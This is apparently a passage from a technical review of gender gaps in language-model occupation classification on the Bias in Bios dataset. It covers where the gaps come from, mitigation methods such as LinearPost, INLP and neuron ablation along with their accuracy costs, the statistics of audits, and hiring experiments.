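When women's share of an occupation in the fine-tuning data was 10 percentage points higher, the TPR ratio was about 6.5% higher. Lowering the pronoun score by 0.3, roughly what debiasing did for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in the TPR ratio. Pronoun scores and TPR ratios correlate at 0.43 in the normal model, but women's share in the biographies explains most of that correlation.

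Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation by dropping biographies of the majority gender, but this barely changed the gaps. Baksi and colleagues got the same result with BERT. So women's share of an occupation predicts the gaps well, but it can't be their direct cause in these models. Both papers suggest that the wording of the biographies matters more. Deleting 75 proxy words did reduce the gaps, whereas balancing the numbers left the wording of the remaining biographies unchanged.

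(The abstract of the paper by Baksi and colleagues says that even slight changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data have a significant effect. That fits their experiment with proxy words but not the one with balanced numbers.)

These experiments don't show that pretraining is harmless, because pretraining and fine-tuning data may each be enough to produce a gap. If so, removing only one of them would achieve little. Steed and colleagues found signs of this in a second task, detecting toxic comments. Deleting identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data reduced bias only when the model had no pretraining. A pretrained model had probably already learned from the web how people use those words. For biographies, the equivalent test would remove all gender information from a pretrained model's fine-tuning data, which is much harder than deleting a list of terms.

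There is also some evidence that changes made before fine-tuning can last. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reduce its bias, then fine-tuned it on other tasks. Steed and colleagues cite this work as showing that the first step can reduce bias in the later tasks.

### Do internal measures predict gaps?

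A related dispute is whether bias measured in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems that use them. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT, a popular measure of embedding bias, with violations of equal opportunity and predictive parity in such systems. WEAT measures how closely words for different groups lie to stereotyped words. Across several tasks and languages, they found a positive correlation only in very restricted settings, and often none or a negative one. They advise researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

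Later work traced part of the disagreement to mismatched tests. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists taken from the application's own test data. The correlations became moderate to high for WinoBias, a test of whether a system links "he" or "she" to the right worker in a sentence, but stayed close to zero for hate speech detection. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined another internal measure, which had correlated strongly with bias in the application when researchers used the same dataset for both. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the internal measure was computed on a different dataset.

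A weak correlation in such studies may therefore mean that the internal measure is poor, not that associations from pretraining have no effect. The practical advice still applies either way, because even where the correlation was strong, systems built on embeddings with a WEAT score of zero had a difference of about 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias.

### Prompted models

Zero-shot classification involves no fine-tuning on labelled biographies. If changing a name in a prompt changes the predicted occupation, the model must have learned the association in pretraining or when its developer trained it to follow instructions. The results for RoBERTa and BERT therefore don't carry over to prompted models.

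In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using WinoBias sentences rather than biographies. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the sentence contained a male pronoun than when it contained a female one. They measured this both from the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as the next words and by asking a multiple-choice question.

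The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. Changing the examples in the prompt, including whether they fitted or contradicted stereotypes, left the correlation at 0.90 or higher. Training the models to follow instructions also made little difference to the pattern of bias.

In Llama 3 70B, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points when the researchers asked a question. The difference also depended heavily on how clear the sentence was. With examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged a difference of 45.9 points when the grammar allowed either occupation, but 5.6 points when it allowed only one. If biographies work the same way, a model's associations will matter most for people whose biographies fit two occupations, such as physician and surgeon.

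Sivakumar and colleagues describe their results as correlations and make no causal claim. Their two measurements also come from the same model and the same sentences, so a high correlation is less surprising than it would be for two separate tests.

### Training on generated biographies

A model's associations could also grow stronger if it trains on text that language models wrote. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers for each occupation. The model then wrote new biographies, which they used as training data, and they repeated this for five rounds.

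The researchers generated the text in two ways. In the seeded version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, so almost half of the training text was still written by humans. In the few-shot version, it received three human biographies as examples and wrote a new one. They either continued training the latest model in each round or started again from an earlier one.

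The combined gap in this paper is the root mean square (RMS) of the gaps for individual occupations. The main text leaves out the square root, but the appendix calls the combined gap an RMS, and the RMS of the published occupation gaps matches the reported figure. The numbers below are therefore in percentage points. They come from the paper's easier test, which has two possible answers.

| Training text | After human text | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
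|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, latest model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot, latest model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, earlier model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, earlier model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | n/a |

The last row is the control, in which the model kept training on human biographies. All 20 gaps after training on generated text are larger than any gap in the control. This supports the claim that generated text, rather than repeated training alone, increased the gap. The test biographies stayed the same, so the change must come from what the model learned.

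The paper also describes bias as becoming "progressively" stronger, but the evidence for that is weaker. In two of the four settings, more than half of the largest increase came in the first round, and in every setting the gap was lower after round 5 than at its peak. With few-shot text and the latest model, the gap peaked at 18.8 in round 2 and then fell almost to its starting point. Over the same rounds, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.7%, and the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, dropped to 24.6%, about the same as guessing. The gap may have shrunk because the model was losing the ability to distinguish occupations. But this explanation is uncertain, because accuracy also fell in the control, to 74.3%, without a clear change in the gap.

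The figures come without margins of error, and a single occupation can change them a lot. With seeded text and the latest model, the gap for physicians rose from 5 points in round 3 to 44 in round 4, then fell to 12 in round 5. Without that jump, the peak of 20.4 would have been about 18.6.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on generated text reinforces associations already present in the human biographies. The results for nurses in the same setting fit this well: women's TPR was 8.8 points higher than men's after training on human text, and 42.8 points higher after round 5. For professors, women's deficit grew from 21.7 to 31.2 points. But for surgeons, most of whom are men, the gap almost disappeared, going from a 4.4-point deficit for women to a 0.2-point advantage. Among filmmakers, who are also mostly men, women's advantage grew from 2.6 to 28.7 points.

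## Ways of closing the gap and what they cost in accuracy

Developers can try to close a gap in true-positive rates (TPRs) by changing the classifier's outputs, the language model's internal representations, the training data or the prompt. Most methods that narrow the gap reduce accuracy somewhat. Several popular methods have little effect on either accuracy or the gap.

Any cost needs a yardstick, because a developer can always shrink the gaps by making the classifier worse. Xian and colleagues compare each method with a deliberately crude alternative. For a random share q of biographies, the developer replaces the classifier's answer with "professor", the most common occupation. Every gap then shrinks by the same share, and accuracy moves towards 30%, the share of professors in Bias in Bios:

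new gap = (1 − q) × old gap

new accuracy = (1 − q) × old accuracy + q × 30%

If a classifier is 80% accurate, halving its gaps this way costs 25 points of accuracy. A useful method has to cost less.

Switching to another language model can lower accuracy more than random answering would for the same reduction in the gap. In measurements by Kher and colleagues, moving from Gemma2-9B to Qwen3-8B cuts the gap in predicted shares from 23.5% to 20.7% and lowers accuracy by 7.8 points. Answering "professor" at random would cut the gap by the same amount and lower accuracy by about 5.3 points.

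### Separate cut-offs and random answers

Hardt and colleagues proposed changing only the classifier's outputs. To equalise true-positive rates, the developer gives each gender its own cut-off, so that a woman might need a lower probability than a man to get the label "surgeon".

Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because moving a cut-off changes both the TPR and the false-positive rate (FPR). If the classifier separates surgeons from other people better among men than among women, there may be no useful pair of cut-offs that equalises both rates. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* describes the solution as adding randomness to the predictions for the better-served group.

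In an invented example, a classifier has a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 5% for men, compared with 70% and 10% for women. The developer keeps the classifier's answer for a random 75% of men. For the other 25%, the developer ignores the biography and assigns "surgeon" with a probability of 25%:

men's new TPR = 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 25% = 70%

men's new FPR = 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%

Equalized odds now holds, but no woman gets a better result than before. Among 1,000 men, 200 of them surgeons, mistakes double from 70 to 140.

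Equal opportunity alone doesn't require this. The developer can lower the women's cut-off until their TPR reaches 85%, but this produces more false positives among women. Either way, the system has to use each person's gender when it classifies them.

### Adjusting outputs without recorded gender

The same paper's method, LinearPost, replaces recorded gender with a probability inferred from the text. For equal opportunity, its formula amounts to giving each occupation y an adjusted score:

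score(y) = P(woman and y | text) × (1 + b_w) + P(man and y | text) × (1 + b_m)

The classifier adds an adjustment to each occupation's score, b_w for women and b_m for men, and picks the occupation with the highest total. Each occupation has its own b_w and b_m. If they are all zero, this is the ordinary classifier. A positive b_w for "surgeon" makes it recognise female surgeons more often.

An optimisation program finds the adjustments that meet the chosen tolerance with the fewest errors. It gives women and men in the same occupation adjustments of opposite sign, each inversely proportional in size to the number of people of that gender in the occupation. Men are about 85% of the surgeons in Bias in Bios, so an adjustment of +0.46 for female surgeons would come with −0.08 for male surgeons.

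Suppose a biography has a 50% chance of being a physician's and a 40% chance of being a surgeon's, and the adjustments for physicians are zero, so the score for "physician" stays at 0.50. If the text is 90% likely to be about a woman, the score for "surgeon" is 0.36 × 1.46 + 0.04 × 0.92 = 0.56, and the classifier labels the biography "surgeon". If it is 90% likely to be about a man, the score for "surgeon" is 0.39, and the classifier labels it "physician".

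On Bias in Bios with a fine-tuned BERT, LinearPost achieved a better balance of accuracy and fairness than a competing method that also adjusts outputs. The competing method ran out of memory on equalized odds, which needs 3,136 constraints for 28 occupations and two genders.

They also tried adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. A second network is trained to predict gender from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier is penalised when those predictions are correct. Methods that intervene during training sometimes kept more accuracy, but they usually could not make the gap as small as LinearPost did, particularly with many classes.

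With LinearPost, accuracy falls faster as the permitted gap approaches zero. Part of this drop may be an unavoidable result of requiring fairness. But very small gaps also require the adjustments to fit the sample closely, including its noise, and they make errors in the inferred gender more harmful. The adjustments also depend on the original cut-offs, so a developer who later changes the classifier to assign a label more readily has to recalculate them.

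### Closed models

Closed models don't expose their weights or embeddings, which many fairness methods require. Xian and colleagues designed a method that needs only the probabilities of the model's answers. On Bias in Bios it works as follows:

1. The developer sends the model two prompts about each biography. One asks for the person's occupation and lists the 28 options, and the other asks whether the person is female or male.
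2. The developer adds each of the two log probabilities for gender to each of the 28 for occupation. This gives 56 numbers, one for each combination, such as "female surgeon".
3. A logistic regression on labelled biographies turns the 56 numbers into calibrated probabilities.
4. The developer trains a small fair classifier on these probabilities. New biographies go through the same two prompts and then through this classifier.

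In general, the method requires asking about gender separately for each possible occupation, which would take 29 prompts. Xian and colleagues asked only once, reasoning that pronouns usually reveal gender whatever the occupation.

For the small classifier, they tried LinearPost and MinDiff, a neural network that minimises

prediction error + λ × difference between women's and men's outputs

For equalized odds, MinDiff compares the outputs within each occupation. A larger λ gives smaller gaps and usually lower accuracy.

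The experiments used 20,000 biographies for training, another 20,000 for choosing settings and 50,000 for testing. The language models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o.

The starting point, the most accurate classifier in the comparison, violated equalized odds by 49 points, meaning that women's and men's rates differed by that much for at least one pair of true and predicted occupations. Some of this gap may be noise, since a test set of that size has only about 17 female rappers. The largest demographic parity gap was only 9.0 points, close to the true difference between the share of women and the share of men who are nurses, so an auditor who checked only parity could have missed the problem.

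The fair classifiers generally beat the "professor" baseline on both closed and open models. Xian and colleagues plot the trade-offs as curves and summarise each by the area under it. This ranks the methods but doesn't give a single figure for the accuracy lost in closing the gap.

For open models, the calibrated probabilities generally worked better than embeddings, which contain thousands of numbers and so need more training data. In a test on income data, embeddings worked better once the training set was large enough. A developer with an open model and hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies might therefore get better results from embeddings.

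### Removing gender from embeddings

Ravfogel and colleagues developed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes gender information from embeddings before the final layer uses them. A linear classifier learns weights w that predict gender from an embedding x. INLP then subtracts the part of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] × w

For example, if w = (1, 2) and x = (4, 3), then w · x = 10 and w · w = 5. The method subtracts (10/5)w = (2, 4) from x, which leaves x′ = (2, −1). The product w · x′ is now 0, as it is for every other embedding after the subtraction, so this gender classifier makes the same prediction for everyone.

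After one direction is removed, another linear classifier may still predict gender from a different one. INLP therefore trains a new gender classifier on the altered embeddings, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear classifiers predict gender no better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds for BERT. In each round, they trained the gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation, because equal opportunity compares women and men within an occupation. After the last round, they retrained the final layer to predict occupations from the altered embeddings.

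The table shows the root mean square (RMS) of the TPR gaps. The last column shows how much accuracy the "professor" yardstick would lose for the same reduction.

| Text representation | Accuracy | RMS gap | Change in accuracy | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 | +1.9 | −18.8 |
| Word embeddings | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 | −5.1 | −24.8 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 | −5.7 | −24.6 |

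INLP roughly halved the true-positive-rate gaps for BERT with less than a quarter of the yardstick's loss of accuracy, even though names and pronouns stayed in the biographies. The correlation between the gaps and women's share of the occupation fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Accuracy probably fell because the directions INLP removes to hide gender may also help to distinguish surgeons from physicians.

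INLP may not need hundreds of rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaces them with a single projection that removes the direction between the average embeddings for each gender. In tests on word embeddings, this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the embedding space less.

A single projection can work because it makes the two averages equal. Any linear score then has the same average for women and men:

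w · (average for women) − w · (average for men) = 0

Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that the average embedding is the same for each gender if and only if no linear classifier can predict gender from the embeddings with a lower loss than a constant guess. Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

### Why removing gender doesn't guarantee equal rates

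Ravfogel and colleagues say that their method doesn't, in general, produce equal opportunity. One reason is that they count it as successful when no linear classifier can predict gender more accurately than guessing the majority gender, which permits large gaps in occupations with a gender imbalance.

The 2019 bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points. Someone who tried to infer surgeons' gender from these results, by guessing "woman" for each surgeon the classifier missed and "man" for each one it found, would be right about 67% of the time. Guessing "man" for everyone would be right 85% of the time, because most surgeons are men. A gap of this size therefore doesn't necessarily help anyone infer gender more accurately than by always guessing the majority.

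True-positive rates can differ between genders even when average scores are equal. Suppose the label "surgeon" requires a score of at least 5. All male surgeons score 6, while 60% of female surgeons score 4 and 40% score 9. The average is 6 for both genders, but the true-positive rate is 100% for men and 40% for women.

Linear methods also leave gender information that nonlinear classifiers can use. On word embeddings, INLP cut the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. This doesn't matter if the final layer is linear, but a developer who puts a neural network on top may bring the gap back.

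*Shielded Representations* (2023) targets this problem by using a neural network to find the gender information. If the network gives a probability p that an embedding belongs to a woman, the method reduces

½ × [log p − log(1 − p)]²

This is zero when p is 50%, so the method pushes each embedding towards a point where the network gives each gender equal probability. That hides gender better, but hiding gender is a different goal from equalising TPRs.

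### Disabling parts of the model

Researchers can also try to find and disable the parts of a model that connect gender with stereotypes. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* does this with neurons in Llama 3.1 and 3.2, without retraining the models or changing the user's prompt.

The researchers first looked for words that skewed a model's gender predictions. They put words into sentences such as "The gender of this cheerleader is ..." and kept those for which the predictions most strongly favored one gender.

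They then scored the neurons that feed the layer that predicts the next token. The forward version scores a neuron by how much it contributes to lopsided guesses about gender. The backward version states a gender, asks the model to choose a stereotyped word, and scores the neuron by how much it makes the choices for women and men differ. Both versions raise a neuron's activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and add up the effects. Finally, they fixed the highest-scoring neurons at a constant value.

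| Model | Accuracy | Women's accuracy | Men's accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, unmodified | 72.4% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.1, forward | 73.4% | 77.5% | 69.9% | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1, backward | 71.2% | 70.6% | 71.6% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2, unmodified | 71.5% | 74.8% | 68.7% | 25.6 |
| Llama 3.2, forward | 77.3% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 14.9 |
| Llama 3.2, backward | 75.0% | 79.4% | 70.0% | 10.5 |

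The backward version reduced the gap in Llama 3.1 by 77% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the baseline would have lowered accuracy by about 33 points. In Llama 3.2, accuracy rose. These are the best published results for a prompted model on this measure.

However, overall accuracy is a weak check on them. The RMS gives every occupation equal weight, while small occupations barely affect accuracy. A model that stopped recognising rappers would have no gap for rappers and would lose at most 0.35 points of accuracy on the full dataset. The paper's summary figures don't rule this out, so anyone using the method should look at the TPRs for each occupation.

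In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted occupation perfectly. They then split the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret and turned off those that a person judged to be about gender. Afterward, the classifier relied mainly on occupation. The method doesn't need counterexamples, such as female professors, in the training data, but this test used two very different occupations, which are easier to separate than 28.

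### Balancing the training data

Developers can also make gender uninformative in the training data. They can drop biographies of the majority gender, repeat biographies of the minority, or keep everyone and change how much each biography counts. A standard formula for the last option is

weight = P(gender) / P(gender | occupation)

Women are 46.3% of the people in Bias in Bios and 14.9% of the surgeons, so each female surgeon gets a weight of 3.1 and each male surgeon 0.63. After weighting, women make up 46.3% of every occupation.

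Balancing the training data by gender is easy, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's gender after training. But when Steed et al. and Baksi et al. did this by dropping biographies, the gaps barely changed. Reweighting keeps more data, but it also leaves the wording of each biography unchanged.

*Simulating a Bias Mitigation Scenario in Large Language Models* (2025) is more favourable to random oversampling, which repeats biographies from smaller classes, and reports that it reduced the demographic parity difference to 0.45 and the equalized odds difference to 0.48. These figures are hard to interpret. A parity difference of 0.45 is still large, about five times the largest true difference for any occupation in Bias in Bios. The study's original classifier was also 94.0% accurate, compared with 86.3% for Steed and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier, which suggests an easier task.

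### Fairness instructions

The cheapest method is to ask the model to be fair. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* tested three kinds of prompt on the same biographies:

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 accuracy | Llama 3.1 RMS gap | Llama 3.2 accuracy | Llama 3.2 RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4% | 28.5 | 71.5% | 25.6 |
| Asks the model to be fair | 73.7% | 28.9 | 70.5% | 30.9 |
| Asks which answers rely on invalid assumptions | 76.5% | 25.9 | 70.7% | 30.2 |
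| Uses a causal analysis of bias | 77.1% | 30.4 | 54.9% | 29.1 |

Only one of the six results has a smaller gap than the ordinary prompt, and the prompt that produced it increased the gap in the other model. The causal prompt also lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy by more than 16 points. Some of these prompts improve accuracy, but none reliably closes the gap.

Choosing the examples in the prompt more carefully isn't reliable either, since the effects that Aguirre and colleagues found differed from model to model.

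### Scoring the model's reasoning

Hall and colleagues built a more elaborate method for models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained a second model, called a fairness reward model, to score each reasoning step.

Hall and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to predict whether GPT-4o-mini would mark a reasoning step as biased. The training data came from about 255,000 reasoning steps that four Llama models produced while answering 4,395 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. GPT-4o-mini marked 53,500 of these steps as biased.

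To classify a biography, the main model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in an occupation. The reward model gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and a chain's score r is the average of its steps. The chains then vote, with weights proportional to

exp(r / τ)

The setting τ controls how much the scores matter. At τ = 0.2, which Hall and colleagues used for Llama, a chain with a score of 0.93 counts about three times as much as one with a score of 0.70. At τ = 0.01, which they used for Mistral, it counts almost ten billion times as much, so the answer depends almost entirely on the chains rated fairest.

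They tested this on a version of Bias in Bios with four occupations. Compared with the ordinary methods, the TPR gap shrank by more than 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and by about a third for Mistral-7B. Llama lost no significant accuracy, and Mistral kept most of the benefit of voting over many chains. Their tests also covered reoffending and online comments. Simply instructing the model to avoid bias helped in some of the tests but substantially reduced accuracy.

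A 20% cut would reduce a 10-point gap to 8 points, a modest improvement for 32 times as much reasoning. The method also works only on bias that appears in the model's written reasoning. If a model labels a surgeon a physician because of the word "she" but writes only about her hospital and degree, the reward model cannot penalise the bias.

The labels are also rough. In a small check, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of human reviewers on 75% of steps, while the reviewers agreed with one another on 88%. GPT-4o-mini sometimes labeled a step as biased only because the step mentioned a group.

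### Making the better-served group worse off

Several of these methods can close a gap by lowering the higher rate. In the example with random answers, men's results got worse while women's stayed the same. The backward method had a similar effect on Llama 3.1, where women's overall accuracy fell by 5.8 points and men's rose by 2.4. A natural objection is that this kind of equality hurts some people, possibly without helping anyone.

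The answer depends on how people use the labels. The 2019 bag-of-words classifier could satisfy equal opportunity for surgeons in either of these ways, shown here for every 1,000 surgeons:

| | Women found | Men found | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 80 | 606 | 11.6% |
| Men's TPR lowered to 54.5% | 80 | 465 | 14.6% |
| Women's TPR raised to 71% | 104 | 606 | 14.6% |

A recruiter who contacts everyone on the list reaches the same 80 women after men's TPR falls, so no woman gains. But if the recruiter picks 50 surgeons from the list at random, the average number of women contacted rises from 5.8 to 7.3, because the list now has fewer men competing for those 50 places.

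Even so, raising women's TPR is clearly better for the surgeons than lowering men's. It gives women the same share of the list without causing the classifier to miss more male surgeons. It will probably also produce more false positives among women.

LinearPost tends towards this better outcome when the gender with the lower TPR is the minority, because it makes the larger adjustment for the smaller group. If similar shares of female and male surgeons were close to the cut-off, women's TPR would rise by about 14 points and men's would fall by about 2, leaving both near 69%. Using random answers does not have this tendency. Developers should therefore publish each group's TPR before and after the change, and they could also require that neither falls by more than a small amount.

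### Using gender at decision time

Separate cut-offs are legally risky in hiring because they resemble the different cut-off scores for women and men that American law prohibits on employment tests. The developer would be trying to reduce unequal results, which are one kind of discrimination, by treating individuals differently, which is another.

Inferring gender from the text may not avoid the problem of treating people differently by gender. LinearPost needs no record of a person's gender, but it still lowers the decision threshold when the text seems to be about a woman. The method of Xian and colleagues uses gender more explicitly, by prompting the language model to infer it.

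On Bias in Bios, leaving out the question about gender did not worsen the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the 28 occupation probabilities already predict gender fairly well. A developer could therefore drop the question, although the small classifier might still adjust its answers according to gender.

INLP, neuron editing and reweighting look safer in this respect because they use gender information while the developer builds the system, and the finished classifier applies the same rule to everyone. But unlike separate cut-offs and LinearPost, they don't let the developer set the size of the remaining gap.

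### The methods compared

The figures below come from different models and test sets, so they are only a rough guide to which methods are worth trying. Gaps are RMS gaps in points unless otherwise marked in the table.

| Method | What it needs | Gender at decision time | Target | Change in gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs, with random answers if necessary | Scores and labelled examples | Yes | Equal opportunity or equalized odds | Near zero if the data are representative | On credit scores, 6.5 to 19.1 points of maximum profit |
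| LinearPost on a prompted model (Xian and colleagues) | Answer probabilities and labelled examples | Inferred from the text | Parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | Adjustable | Generally below the yardstick |
| INLP on BERT (Ravfogel and colleagues) | Embeddings and gender labels for training | No | No linear gender information | 18.4 → 9.5 | 5.7 points of accuracy |
| Disabling neurons, backward version, Llama 3.1 | The model's weights | No | Answers that don't depend on gender | 28.5 → 6.5 | 1.2 points of accuracy |
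| Disabling neurons, backward version, Llama 3.2 | The model's weights | No | Answers that don't depend on gender | 25.6 → 10.5 | None; accuracy rose 3.5 points |
| Balanced sampling | Gender labels for training | No | Equal numbers in each occupation | Barely changed | Discarded training data |
| Asking Llama 3.2 to be fair | A prompt | No | None in particular | 25.6 → 30.9 | 1.0 point of accuracy |
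| Fairness reward model, Llama-3.2-3B (Hall and colleagues) | A second model and 32 chains of reasoning | No | Unbiased reasoning | TPR gap down by over 20%, four occupations | No significant loss of accuracy |

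## What a gap measured on biographies shows about real decisions

A gap in true-positive rates (TPRs) measured on a few hundred biographies may be partly or entirely due to chance. Even a gap that isn't due to chance may be a poor guide to hiring, because identifying someone's occupation from a biography is a different task from choosing whom to interview.

### Chance in a single gap

If an auditor repeated a test on a new sample of people, the measured gap would change even though the classifier had not. The standard error is the typical size of that change. For one occupation it is

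standard error = √[T_w × (1 − T_w) / n_w + T_m × (1 − T_m) / n_m]

where T_w and T_m are the TPRs for women and men, and n_w and n_m are the numbers of women and men in the test set who hold the occupation. With 100 women, 250 men and a TPR of 70% for both, this gives

√(0.21 / 100 + 0.21 / 250) = 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or roughly 11 points, to either side of the measured gap. So a classifier that recognises women and men equally well could easily show a gap of −8 points in this occupation by chance.

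Most of the error comes from the smaller group. Testing 25,000 men instead of 250 would only reduce the standard error to 4.6 points.

Some published gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The 2019 test set has roughly 480 female and 2,800 male surgeons, so the bag-of-words classifier's gap of −16.5 points for surgeons has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Chance can also hide a real gap. If the true gap were −10 points in the occupation with 100 women and 250 men, the 95% interval would include zero slightly more than half the time. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns that small samples can hide disparities as well as exaggerate them.

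The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of occupations. Suppose each of the 28 occupations had 100 women and 250 men, and no true gap. There would still be a 76% chance that at least one 95% interval excluded zero, and the largest measured gap would typically be about 12 points.

### Averages that exaggerate the gaps

Chance errors inflate the mean absolute gap and the root mean square (RMS), because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. In the example with no true gaps, the mean absolute gap would be about 4.3 points and the RMS about 5.4.

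Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that several common summaries of differences between groups are too high on average for this reason. For a squared gap, the algebra is short:

expected value of (measured gap)² = (true gap)² + (standard error)²

The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the squared standard error from the squared RMS gap and taking the square root. If the measured RMS gap is 10 points and every occupation has a standard error of 5.4 points, the corrected gap is √(100 − 29), or about 8.4 points. Without the correction, the same model will tend to have a larger RMS gap on a small test set than on a large one.

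Auditors often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the test set and recalculates the result each time. This resampling adds to the sampling noise already in the test set. With no true gaps, the RMS in the resampled data would average about 7.7 points in the example, and the resulting interval could exclude the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both sources of noise. On a standard dataset about income, differences between demographic groups were statistically significant under the usual methods but not after the correction.

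Leaving out small groups would also reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues object that this excludes people who may already be marginalised. In an occupation audit, it would also remove the occupations where one gender is scarce, which tended to have the largest gaps in 2019.

### Audits with fewer queries

Testing more people makes a gap more precise, but each query to a commercial model costs money. The method that Hartmann and colleagues published in January 2026 reduces the number of queries by choosing informative biographies. They tested it on GPT-4.1-mini's scores for "professor", estimating the gap between women's and men's AUC (the chance that a random professor outscores a random non-professor of the same gender). The method has four steps:

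1. The auditor queries GPT-4.1-mini about a small starting sample.
2. The auditor trains two small BERT models to match the scores collected so far. One makes the AUC gap as large as the scores allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow.
3. These two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the estimate.
4. The auditor queries the biographies on which the BERT models disagree most, then returns to the second step. The process stops when the interval is narrow enough.

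The method saved a larger share of queries when the estimate had to be more precise. For an average error of 0.02, it needed about a fifth as many queries as stratified random sampling. For an error of 0.05, it needed 148 queries instead of 212. Both targets are loose for this model, because its true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045. An error of 0.05 could make the estimated gap disappear or change direction.

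The intervals were also unreliable on biographies, containing the true gap in only 33% to 37% of rounds, compared with at least 95% in a test on toxic comments. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to differences between BERT and GPT-4.1-mini. The true gap was only about 0.01 outside the interval on average, so the estimates are still useful, but an auditor shouldn't treat the interval as a guarantee.

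A penalty that lowers every woman's score equally can leave the AUC gap unchanged, and an AUC gap can appear without any TPR gap. If the model gives female teachers high scores for "professor", women's AUC falls even if the model labels every female professor correctly. "Professor" is also the largest occupation in the dataset and fairly balanced by gender, so results for professors are a poor guide to results for surgeons or nurses.

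Auditors can also share the work by pooling their counts, but Biswas and colleagues showed that dishonest participants can submit invented counts that make an unfair model look fair.

### What the biographies leave out

Bias in Bios takes its occupation labels from people's descriptions of themselves, not from employment records. It also gives each person only one label, although many people do more than one job. A surgeon who teaches at a medical school may introduce herself as a professor. If the classifier predicts "surgeon", the prediction is scored as a mistake, even though a recruiter looking for surgeons would want to find her. If women and men choose differently between such titles, this can create a TPR gap.

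The dataset has only two genders, inferred from "she" and "he", so an audit based on it can't measure how often a classifier correctly identifies the occupations of people who use other pronouns.

The biographies in Bias in Bios are in English and come from web crawls between 2014 and 2018. They cover 28 occupations, including poets, attorneys and professors, but not truck drivers, secretaries or cleaners. An audit on this dataset therefore reveals little about much of the labour market, or about job applications in other languages.

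A language model's training data may also include the biographies. They come from Common Crawl, which developers widely use for pretraining, and anyone can download a labelled copy from Hugging Face. A model that has memorised a biography's missing first sentence can predict the occupation without inferring it from the rest of the text. This would raise its TPR, and it would distort the gap if the model had memorised more biographies of one gender. An auditor could check for this by testing the model on biographies published after its training data ends.

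### Choosing between candidates

In an occupation audit, the model reads about one person and chooses between occupations, whereas in a hiring test it compares or scores candidates for a fixed occupation.

Wilson and Caliskan published an early test of language models as résumé screeners in 2024. According to Rozado's summary in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026), the embedding models they tested favoured white-associated names and disadvantaged Black men.

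Rozado's own experiment tested 22 chat models on 70 professions. Each model was given a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and chose the better candidate. It then compared the same CVs with the names swapped, so a model whose choices didn't depend on gender would choose women half the time. Across 30,690 decisions, the models chose women 56.9% of the time, and every model chose women more often than men by a statistically significant margin.

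Women were preferred in all 70 professions, although the difference for carpenters was not significant. The preference also tended to be stronger in professions with a larger share of women, with a correlation of 0.48, so it partly followed stereotypes.

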